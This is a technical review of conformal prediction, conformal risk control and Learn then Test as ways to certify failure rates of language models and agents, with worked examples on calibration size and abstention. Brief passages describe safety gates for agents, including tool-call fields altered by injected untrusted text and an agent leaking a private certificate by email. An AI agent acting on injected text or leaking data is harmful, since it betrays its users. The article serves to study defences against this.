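# Limits of Finite-Sample Risk Certification for Deployed AI Systems: What Distribution-Free Guarantees Do and Do Not Promise

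## What does a finite-sample risk certificate say, and how is one computed?

A distribution-free risk certificate is an upper bound on how often an AI system fails. An engineer computes it from a finite sample of labelled examples, and the bound holds whatever distribution the data come from. The methods grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied them to language models, for example to decide which answers an assistant should show or which actions an agent may carry out.

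Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions from the public. General questions make up 90% of its prompts, coding questions 8% and questions about medication doses 2%. For each draft answer, the software computes a doubt score, which tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. The assistant shows the answer if the score is below a cutoff. Otherwise it abstains, which means it withholds the answer or passes the question to a person. The company has to choose the cutoff.

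Each prompt ends with a loss, a number between 0 and 1 for how bad the outcome was. Here the loss is 1 if the user sees a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when the assistant abstains. The risk is the average loss over all the prompts the assistant receives, so at a risk of 5%, one prompt in twenty ends with the user seeing a wrong answer. The company cannot observe the risk directly, since nobody checks most answers, but it can draw 999 prompts at random from its traffic, run the assistant on them and pay experts to mark each draft right or wrong. These n = 999 labelled cases are the calibration set (around 900 general questions, 80 about coding and 20 about doses). The company must keep them separate from anything it used to train the assistant or the doubt score. It also picks a target level α, the largest risk it will accept, say 0.05. A certificate is a statement, computed from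 the calibration set, that the risk is at most α.

The main assumption about the data is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random quantities exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent because each card dealt changes what is left. The 999 calibration prompts and the next user's prompt are exchangeable if someone shown all 1,000 in no particular order could do no better than chance at picking the one that came last. If the company labelled prompts from the summer and the next one arrives in flu season, that person could do better than chance, and the assumption fails. "Distribution-free" means that no further assumption is needed, so the data can follow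 any distribution and the model can be a poor one.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest of these tools returns a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one. Suppose that some of the assistant's prompts come with a fixed list of possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and that the assistant may return several of them. Coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the correct answer, and miscoverage is the probability that it does not. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe:

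1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a prompt, such as one minus the probability that the model assigns to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration prompts.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new prompt, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. The new set misses the correct answer exactly when that answer's score exceeds q.

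The scores of the correct answers for the 999 calibration examples and one new example can be ranked together from smallest to largest. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 1,000th. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score if it takes one of the 50 ranks from 951st to 1,000th, which has probability 50/1,000, or 5%. In general, the new score exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score with probability (n+1−k)/(n+1), and ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the smallest k that makes this probability at most α. Ties can't raise the probability, because an answer whose score equals q is still included in the set. If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the target, and only the set of all possible answers meets it.

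The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even if the scores are random noise. The sets would then be random samples of the possible answers, large enough to include the right one 95% of the time but useless. With a good score, the sets are small for easy prompts and larger for hard ones.

### Conformal risk control

The assistant in the example gives one answer or none, and other systems fail by degrees, as when a medical model misses part of a tumour. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed answers to any bounded loss that falls, or at least never rises, as the cutoff tightens. Write R̂(t) for the average loss on the calibration set at cutoff t, and B for the largest possible loss. The rule is to use the loosest cutoff for which

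n/(n+1) · R̂(t) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

In the example, B is 1. If the assistant shows wrong answers to k calibration prompts, the left side equals (k+1)/1,000, so k can be at most 49. The company can find the cutoff by hand. Suppose 120 of the 999 drafts are wrong. The company sorts those 120 by doubt score, sets the cutoff at the 50th lowest score, and shows only answers that score below it. This shows at most 49 wrong answers and withholds at least 71, along with any correct answers that score at or above the cutoff. If the assistant had made fewer than 50 errors in total, the company could show every answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this form of the rule for a model that solves mathematics problems.

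The proof starts from an imaginary situation in which the company already has the next prompt's label. The company could then compute all 1,000 losses and find the loosest cutoff t* at which their average is at most α. This t* depends on the collection of 1,000 cases, not on their order. By exchangeability, the next prompt is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so its expected loss at t* is the average, which is at most α.

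In reality the label is missing, and the rule fills the gap with the worst value, B. A cutoff that passes the test with B in that place would also pass with the true loss, so the cutoff that the rule selects is never looser than t*. Since the loss does not rise as the cutoff tightens, the expected loss at the selected cutoff is at most α as well. (The proof also needs a strictest setting with a loss of at most α. Abstaining on everything provides one here.)

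The correction keeps the average loss close to the target. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% for the share of tumour pixels missed in images of gut polyps, and the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. For a hierarchical image classifier with a target of 5%, the average loss was 4.99%. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a missed answer, and the two calculations agree, since taking the 950th smallest of 999 scores leaves 49 above it.

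The guarantee depends on the requirement that loss fall as the cutoff tightens. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. For example, suppose there are an enormous number of possible settings, and at each one a prompt fails with probability 99%, independently of the other settings. Given enough settings, one of them will by chance show no failures on all 999 calibration prompts. The rule can select that setting, and the next prompt will still fail with probability 99%. A monotone loss rules this out because failures at neighbouring cutoffs can't vary independently.

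The simplest repair replaces the loss at each cutoff with the worst loss at that cutoff or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but causes many needless abstentions unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the procedure stable, meaning that leaving out one case does not raise the loss above that of an ideal rule with access to every label. The second shows that stability bounds the risk, so it also applies to other stable procedures. If instability adds at most β to the risk, it is enough for the ideal rule's risk to be at most α − β. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares these two approaches with a third that gives an explicit finite-sample bound without assuming stability.

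### Learn then Test

Conformal risk control bounds the risk averaged over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still yield a cutoff whose risk is above 5%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) requires the deployed cutoff to have risk at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Here δ, the confidence error, is the allowed probability of drawing a calibration set that produces a false certificate.

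Their method certifies a cutoff if a hypothesis test rejects the claim that its risk exceeds 5%. If the risk were exactly 5%, the number of failures among 999 independent prompts would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of about 50. The p-value is the probability under that distribution of seeing no more failures than the company saw. It is 0.044 for 38 failures and 0.061 for 39, so with δ = 0.05 a single cutoff passes with at most 38 failures, an observed rate of 3.8%. Conformal risk control accepts 49 failures, far too many to pass this test, since a count that low or lower would occur almost half the time if the true risk were 5%.

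The calculation requires that the draws be independent and from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability, and that the company fix the cutoff before looking at the calibration data. The exact binomial formula also requires each loss to be either 0 or 1. For losses in between, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the more conservative Hoeffding-Bentkus inequality, which lowers the allowance in the example from 38 failures to a total loss of 35.

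Most companies will want to try more than one cutoff, which raises the chance that one with too high a risk passes by luck. Suppose the company tests ten and deploys the loosest that passes. If all ten had a risk just above 5%, each could pass with a probability of nearly 5%, and the probability that at least one passed could be almost 50%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of tests. Each cutoff then needs a p-value of at most 0.005, which allows up to 32 failures.

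A less conservative remedy is to test the cutoffs in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stop at the first that fails. This procedure issues a false certificate only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe cutoff it tests, which happens with probability at most δ. Because each test uses the full δ, the allowance stays at 38. Angelopoulos and colleagues found large improvements over Bonferroni in their experiments, though a badly chosen order can end the search early.

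Conformal risk control can search over every cutoff without correcting for the search because its loss is monotone in the cutoff. Learn then Test makes that correction, so it doesn't need a monotone loss. It can therefore bound the selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those shown, which may rise as the cutoff tightens if correct answers drop out faster than wrong ones.

### How language models use these tools

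The best-known application, described in Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), filters the claims in a model's answer. A long answer is often mostly correct. If a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th president, only the birthplace needs to be removed. The procedure uses GPT-4 to split an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contain the claim. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest.

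Mohri and Hashimoto calibrate on whole answers. For each labelled prompt, they find the lowest threshold at and above which all surviving claims are supported. They then take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these thresholds, as in split conformal prediction. With 25 calibration prompts and α = 0.2, this is the 21st smallest. By the rank argument, a new filtered answer has no unsupported claims with probability at least 80%. An answer that has lost all its claims counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that anything useful remains.

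Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without an unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it produced a similar gain and removed about a tenth. Fifty prompts per dataset is a small sample for judging how much a filter removes, but measured correctness closely matched the target when averaged over 1,000 random splits. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the procedure's requirement, the reference facts must imply each retained claim separately, so a filtered proof can keep a true step and lose the one it depends on.

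Abstention is closer to the running example. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) describes a rule for when a model should reply "I don't know". The model samples several responses to a question and rates how similar they are, and a calibrated threshold on this rating bounds the rate of hallucinated answers. Chen and Li avoid the extra samples by computing a doubt score from a single answer. The score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens (word fragments), based on probabilities the model already produces. They calibrated an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 competition problems with a target of 6.5%. Wrong answers shown fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all test problems, while correct answers shown fell from 29.3% to 16.7%.

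Developers can use the same statistics to choose a prompt. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) compares candidate prompts by upper bounds on risk instead of average performance on a validation set. Its bounds also cover worst-case responses and disparities between users. The software library MAPIE has some ready-made implementations of risk control, and its guide *How to control LLM risks?* recommends risk control for guardrails that censor unwanted content.

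A certificate for an agent, which acts through other software, concerns the agent's actions. *CORA* (2026) covers agents that operate mobile phones. A second model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and a calibrated threshold determines whether the agent proceeds or abstains. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) assess single fields in a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. Their loss is 1 when untrusted text has changed the field against the user's wishes and the gate lets it through. They calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field.

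Some harms arise only from a sequence of steps. An agent may read a private certificate, copy a line into a note and later email the note to an outsider. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) therefore count the loss over a whole episode. The loss is 1 if any harm on a predefined list occurs before the gate stops the agent. A looser threshold never stops the agent sooner, so the loss is monotone and the standard rule applies. They replayed 984 logged episodes for each of two models and randomly split the episodes 200 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. The average episode loss stayed below every target they plotted.

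### Reading the certificate

In the running example, the company draws 999 prompts from the assistant's traffic, labels them, and sets the cutoff by the rule. Under the conformal certificate, the probability that the assistant then shows a wrong answer to one more prompt from the same traffic is at most 5%. This probability averages over the draw of calibration prompts, the new prompt and, as Chen and Li make explicit, the randomness in the model's text generation. Under Learn then Test, the risk averages only over the new prompt and the generation, and δ separately accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative calibration draw.

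Both certificates are marginal guarantees over inputs, meaning they apply to the average failure rate across the whole mixture of general, coding and dose questions. The failure rate on dose questions alone may be much higher. The 5% is also a share of all prompts, including those where the assistant abstains.

The first condition for relying on the figure is that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Chen and Li calibrated a cutoff on one collection of mathematics problems, with a target of 6.5%, and then applied it to a second collection, where a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 9.8% of the problems. The source also determines what counts as one case. Rahman and colleagues note that fields from the same episode may be correlated, in which case the number of fields overstates the evidence.

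The system must also stay as it was when the company calibrated it. Chen and Li freeze the model, its sampling settings and the doubt score before they calibrate. Yu and colleagues also freeze the list of harms, the candidate thresholds and the rules for cleaning inputs. Their replayed episodes are a valid guide to live behaviour only if the gate does nothing visible until it stops the agent. If the gate issued warnings first, they could change what the agent does next, and the company would have to collect new episodes with the warnings in place.

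The people who label the calibration set must define failure as the company does when it quotes the figure. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier annotations by paid crowd-workers that they did the labelling themselves, counting subjective statements as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported. Their certificate does not bound the risk for someone who classifies such statements differently.

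## How much calibration data does a strict certificate need, and what is its probability taken over?

The company in the running example labels 999 prompts once, sets one cutoff and uses it for every later prompt. The 5% in its conformal certificate is an average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn. If the company drew a fresh set before each prompt, the assistant would show wrong answers at most 5% of the time in the long run. Because the company keeps one cutoff, its risk is fixed, perhaps at 4% or 6%, and does not move toward 5% as the assistant serves more prompts.

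### The spread around the target

In split conformal prediction, the deployed threshold q is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. If the calibration cases are independent and the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal, the coverage of q follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This is because the coverage of q is the share of the population that scores below it. For each calibration case, the share of the population that scores below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage of q therefore has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which is this Beta distribution.

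The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), which is the marginal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail gives the probability of a bad calibration draw. The variance is about α(1−α)/(n+2), as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, so the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n. For a target of 90% coverage, the Beta distribution gives these figures:

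| Calibration cases | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | largest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

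Coverage typically lies between 84% and 96% with 100 calibration cases, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. At either size, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%. The risk of the cutoff in the running example follows the same kind of distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the company's actual risk may well be 6%.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) tabulates the smallest calibration set size that keeps coverage within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. Using a normal approximation to the Beta distribution, we need about 140 calibration cases to keep coverage within 5 percentage points of 90% with 95% probability, and about 3,500 to keep it within 1 point.

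### Which methods control the deployed threshold

Learn then Test gives a calibration-conditional guarantee, meaning one about the threshold actually in use. Split conformal prediction gives one too if the user adjusts the threshold using the Beta distribution. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the user takes the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st, or the 916th smallest of 1,000 instead of the 901st. This adjustment makes the prediction sets larger, but the increase shrinks as n grows.

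Some other conformal methods can't offer this. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) compares split conformal prediction with three methods that use all the data for training. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer to the new input. Jackknife+ retrains it once for each data point, leaving that point out, and CV+ leaves out a larger block each time.

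In the worst case, full conformal prediction and jackknife+ can provably meet a 90% marginal target with almost perfect coverage for about 90% of training sets and almost none for the other 10%. More data does not help, because the probability of drawing a training set with near-zero coverage is at least α − 6√(log n / n), where α = 0.1 is the target error rate and n is the number of training points. This lower bound is above zero only when n exceeds about 38,000, and it then rises towards α.

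The proof for full conformal prediction uses an artificial learning algorithm that gives every input a position on a clock face. To predict for one input, the algorithm adds up the positions of all the others. For a new input, the others are the training set, so the sum is the same for every new input. If that sum lands in a marked tenth of the clock face, the model is wrong on every new input. For a training input, the sum leaves out that input and includes the new one, so it usually lands outside the marked tenth. The errors on the training data are therefore mostly small, and the method does not widen its intervals.

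Real algorithms are rarely so contrived, but Bian and Barber also found high miss rates in a simulation of ordinary linear regression with 500 training examples. With 500 features, small changes in the data changed the fit a great deal, and full conformal prediction and jackknife+ missed far more than 10% of answers in a large fraction of trials. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, both methods missed about 10%. Split conformal prediction missed about 10% in every setting, because its calibration errors are independent once the model is fixed. CV+ missed about 10% or fewer, although its proven bound is roughly 2α. A company that calibrates a frozen language model on separate data is using the split method, so it avoids this failure and has to account only for the Beta spread.

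The difference between average and realised risk also applies to agents that chain several calibrated steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies pipelines that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. If each of two steps has an average risk of at most 5%, the average risk that at least one step fails is at most 10%. This average is over the possible outcomes of training and calibration, so a particular pipeline can still fail more than 10% of the time. To certify that pipeline, its operator has to freeze it and audit a fresh sample of complete runs.

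In Li's experiments, a large enough audit of whole runs gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the sum of the steps' budgets, but a small audit gave a looser bound than that sum.

### Two criticisms of the average guarantee

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee assumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, which hospitals can't do. They trained a classifier to recognise nine tissue types in colon images and calibrated it many times on small samples, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared at 200 images.

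The result agrees with theory, since the Beta distribution predicts 19.7% for 10 cases. The criticism shows that a guarantee "valid for any sample size" doesn't justify calibrating on ten patients. A defender can reply that a calibration-conditional guarantee solves the problem, and Kladny and colleagues exempt Learn then Test and similar methods from their criticism. They object that calibration-conditional guarantees are uninformative unless the sample is very large, but that limit comes from the amount of data. A system that fails 25% of the time has a more than 5% chance of passing ten cases without a failure, so no distribution-free method can use ten clean cases to certify a much lower failure rate at 95% confidence.

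*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average guarantee with a probability statement about the coverage of a single predictor. Its method approaches standard conformal prediction as the calibration set grows. The paper applies the method to engineering models that predict, for example, stress on an aircraft, where data for any one region may be sparse.

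Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to frequentist probability because they want a statement about risk given the losses the user observed, not an average over other calibration sets the user could have drawn. Their method sorts the n calibration losses and adds the worst possible loss, B, at the end. The sorted losses divide the population into n + 1 slices of unknown size. These sizes follow a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total of 1 at random without favouring any slice. Assigning each slice the loss at its upper end gives a distribution for an upper bound on the risk, and the bound holds for any prior consistent with the data. The user then picks the loosest threshold at which this bound is at most α with, say, 95% probability. Conformal risk control uses only the mean of the same distribution.

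An average guarantee is weak protection for a single deployment, as tests by Snell and Griffiths confirm. They compared conformal risk control with their own method on random splits of a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images each. The threshold from conformal risk control exceeded the target risk in 43.8% of splits and theirs in 5.1%, though their prediction sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 labels instead of 2.93. In a simulation with 10 calibration cases and a target risk of 40%, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.9% of trials and their method in 0.1%.

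They are weaker evidence against frequentist methods in general. The experiment on photographs included a frequentist method with a calibration-conditional guarantee, and it never exceeded the target. Its sets were larger, averaging 3.57 labels, but Snell and Griffiths ran it with a loose bound (Hoeffding's inequality), and a sharper bound would narrow the gap. When every loss is 0 or 1, the Bayesian and frequentist methods agree exactly. With k failures among n cases, the Bayesian upper bound has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and requiring it to be at most α with 95% probability is algebraically the same as the binomial test in Learn then Test. In the running example, both allow 38 failures.

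Snell and Griffiths also argue that frequentist methods make it hard to use prior knowledge, but a frequentist can put that knowledge into the conformal score. Angelopoulos and Bates use a Bayesian model's predictions as the score, so a good prior makes the sets smaller, and the coverage guarantee holds even if the prior is bad. Another reason to keep the frequentist guarantee is that clinical trials under the US Food and Drug Administration must show explicit frequentist error control even when their design is Bayesian, as *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. The Bayesian version also keeps the main assumption about the data, that deployment data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies this requirement as the method's limit.

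### How many clean cases a strict target takes

The smallest useful sample is one with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is α, the probability that n independent cases all succeed is (1−α)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of α or more with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be at most δ, which gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1−α).

At 95% confidence, a target of 5% takes 59 clean cases. A target of 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about 3 million. For small α the answer is close to 3/α. (The same count applies within a group, so the 20 dose questions in the calibration set could not certify a risk below 14% by themselves.)

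No distribution-free method can provide this guarantee with fewer examples. Any rule that issues the certificate after fewer failure-free examples will, with probability greater than δ, also issue it for a system whose failure rate is just above α. Li proves a similar limit for detecting whether two steps of an agent ever fail together. If they fail together in one run in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

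In practice a developer needs more than the minimum of 59 cases, because even a good system sometimes fails. A system with a true risk of 2.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 93 cases, and allowing two raises it to 124.

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would produce 1,000 failures daily. It would receive the 3 million prompts needed for the sample in about four minutes, but labelling them at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years. Certifying an average of one failure a day would take 3 billion clean cases and 25,000 person-years of labelling.

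The argument comes from research on software for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, certifying that rate takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several independently written programs, because no feasible test can show that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

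The problem also arises at much looser targets. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies Learn then Test to models that score yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a prompt or discard a document. The risk is the share of harmful inputs among those allowed through, or of relevant documents among those discarded. With a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate. Without one, the system has to block every prompt or keep every document. Relaxing the limit to 15% raised the number to 24, and even a limit of 50% left 11 without a certificate.

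At the 5% limit, the formula requires at least 45 allowed cases, and the calibration sets held between 250 and 1,051 cases in total. Sample size was only part of the difficulty, because some models separated harmful inputs from harmless ones too poorly to pass with any amount of calibration data. Fine-tuning one small model raised the number of settings in which it was certified from 13 to 31 out of 36.

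The refusals also prevented errors. None of the 10 certified thresholds had a risk above 5% on the test data. A simpler rule, which accepts any threshold whose observed calibration risk is within the limit, found a threshold for 23 combinations, and 19 of those thresholds had a test risk above 5%.

### Reaching rarer failures by assumption

A regulator might want to certify a failure rate far too low for a company to measure by counting failures. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate and a range of disturbances, such as glare on a camera. The developer would then test the system by sampling, without examining the model's internals. Their example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, taken from aviation. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

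The sampling has two levels, and only the upper one is distribution-free. At the lower level, a tool called RoMA randomly disturbs one input many times and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these scores do not follow a normal distribution, RoMA transforms them to make them more nearly normal. It then estimates the probability of a failure from the fitted normal curve. At the upper level, gRoMA averages these probabilities over a random sample of inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality holds for any distribution of bounded values, but the averaged probabilities come from the normal curve, so the final figure still depends on the assumption of normality. The sample includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the disturbance, so the figure leaves out the model's ordinary errors.

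Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption can fail. When researchers added random typing errors to the inputs of language models, the scores often failed the normality test even after the transformation. The estimates were still close (94.44% against a true value of 94.61% in one case), but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost. They suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, but this could exclude the inputs on which the system behaves worst.

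An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for an estimate near 94%, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Passing a normality test doesn't solve this problem, because a few thousand scores contain almost no information about events that rare. Levy and Perl also suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion.

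In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues openly assume that the trend among the riskiest test prompts continues in a much larger set. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces a given harmful output, which can be informative even if the output never appears in a normal test. They then use extreme value theory to fit the trend in the highest probabilities and extend it to predict the worst prompt in the larger set. They checked these forecasts against query volumes up to 1,000 times larger than those used for fitting.

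The forecast gives a developer information about failures too rare to count, using fewer tests than zero-failure testing would need. It assumes that the tail continues the trend fitted to the test data. If a rare phrase triggers harmful behaviour and no test prompt resembles that phrase, the fitted trend won't reflect it. The checks are evidence that the assumption held for the models and behaviours tested, but they don't make the forecast a distribution-free bound.

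### Reusing a calibration set

Labels are expensive, so a company will be tempted to test each new version of its assistant on the same 999 prompts. Testing several versions calls for the same Bonferroni correction as testing several cutoffs. For 12 versions, the correction lowers the number of failures allowed in the running example from 38 to 32.

This correction is enough if the company fixed all 12 versions and their cutoffs before it looked at any results, or if it learns only whether each version passed and stops at the first pass. If it continues after a pass, each result can influence what it builds next, and across the 12 tests it could end up testing any of 4,095 possible versions. Dividing δ by 4,095 keeps the guarantee valid and lowers the allowance to 23 failures.

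No such correction is available once the developers see which prompts failed. They could add a patch that only corrects the answers to those 999 prompts. The new version would pass with no failures, but its risk on other prompts would be the same. Ordinary debugging has a milder form of this effect, because developers fix the failures they have seen. Messoudi and Mansar therefore require calibration data that is independent of both the model and the list of thresholds to test. A company that has used its calibration set to improve the assistant can keep it as training data but needs newly labelled prompts for the next certificate.

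## What does the certified number count as a failure?

The company's certificate bounds a joint risk, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the assistant answers and the answer is wrong. Someone reading an answer cares more about the selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong. The selective risk equals the joint risk divided by the share of prompts that get an answer. If the joint risk is 5% and the assistant answers 20% of prompts, 25% of the shown answers are wrong.

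A system can meet a joint bound even if every answer it gives is wrong. An assistant that answered 5% of its prompts, all incorrectly, would satisfy the 5% target. Chen and Li's mathematics model met its 6.5% target for joint risk, yet about 26% of the answers it showed were wrong, down from 51% without abstention.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, point out that conformal risk control bounds only the joint risk. The meaning of "coverage" also varies in this literature. In work on selective prediction, such as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), it means the share of inputs that the system answers.

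To certify the selective risk with Learn then Test, the company counts only the answers shown. Suppose it fixes a cutoff in advance, and 200 of the 999 calibration drafts pass. For a selective risk of 5% at 95% confidence, the binomial test allows at most 4 wrong answers among those 200, while the conformal rule for joint risk would allow 49.

### The abstention floor

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the least abstention that a target for selective risk requires. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the system answered everything, and let p be the share of inputs it answers. The answered inputs contribute at most αp to μ, because their average loss is at most α. The rest contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So

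μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In one of Kotte's examples, a model with 72 billion parameters picks out names in news text. Its base risk is 0.24, so to meet a target of 0.10 it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters has a base risk of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 35.6%. More calibration data can't lower these minimums, because they follow from arithmetic on averages.

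A system reaches the floor only if everything it withholds is a complete failure. If its confidence score is pure noise, the selective risk stays at 24% however much it withholds. The joint risk is easier to reduce. In the same example, the floor on the share of inputs withheld is μ − α, or 14%, and even random abstention meets the 10% target if the system answers at most about 42% of inputs.

Kotte tried to certify the selective risk of six open-weight models on eight datasets, using up to six confidence scores and targets from 5% to 20%. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of the 716 combinations. A bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a sequential betting method certified 80. Losses varied little in 88 combinations, and the betting method certified 72 of these but only 8 of the other 628. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its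 target on the test data.

The floor explains only part of this low success rate. On the news text, the average base risk of 36% requires abstaining on 28% of inputs to meet a 10% target, which some companies would accept. Weak confidence scores also contributed. Given one good and one bad output from that dataset, a score based on token probabilities ranked the good one higher only about 54% of the time. A score based on agreement among repeated samples did so 71% of the time.

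The search procedure also made certification harder. Kotte considered only cutoffs that at least 20 calibration outputs passed, tested them from strictest to loosest, and stopped at the first failure. With 20 outputs and no losses, the Hoeffding bound is still 27%, above every target. A combination whose strictest cutoff left so few outputs therefore failed at once, even if a looser cutoff could have passed the test.

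### Guarantees for each action

Selective risk is the risk when a system takes one of two actions, showing an answer rather than abstaining. Other systems choose among more actions, and an average over all of them can hide a high failure rate for one. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of surgery. Suppose a system recommends surgery to 40 patients and monitoring to 960, and 20 patients in each group have a worse outcome than the system promised. The overall failure rate is 4%, but the rate for surgery is 50%.

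An action-conditional guarantee limits the failure rate separately for each action. Zhu and colleagues start from a set of plausible diagnoses for the patient. The system finds each action's worst outcome across that set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. A failure is an outcome worse than that one, which can happen only if the true diagnosis is outside the set. The guarantee therefore holds if, among the patients who receive each action, the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α.

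Calibration is difficult because a larger set can change the recommended action, which moves the patient into a different group. Zhu and colleagues therefore fit the thresholds for all actions together. They add the new patient to the calibration data with each possible diagnosis in turn, refit the thresholds, and keep the diagnosis if it falls inside the resulting set. They prove that this gives the required coverage for every action on a finite list, averaged over calibration draws.

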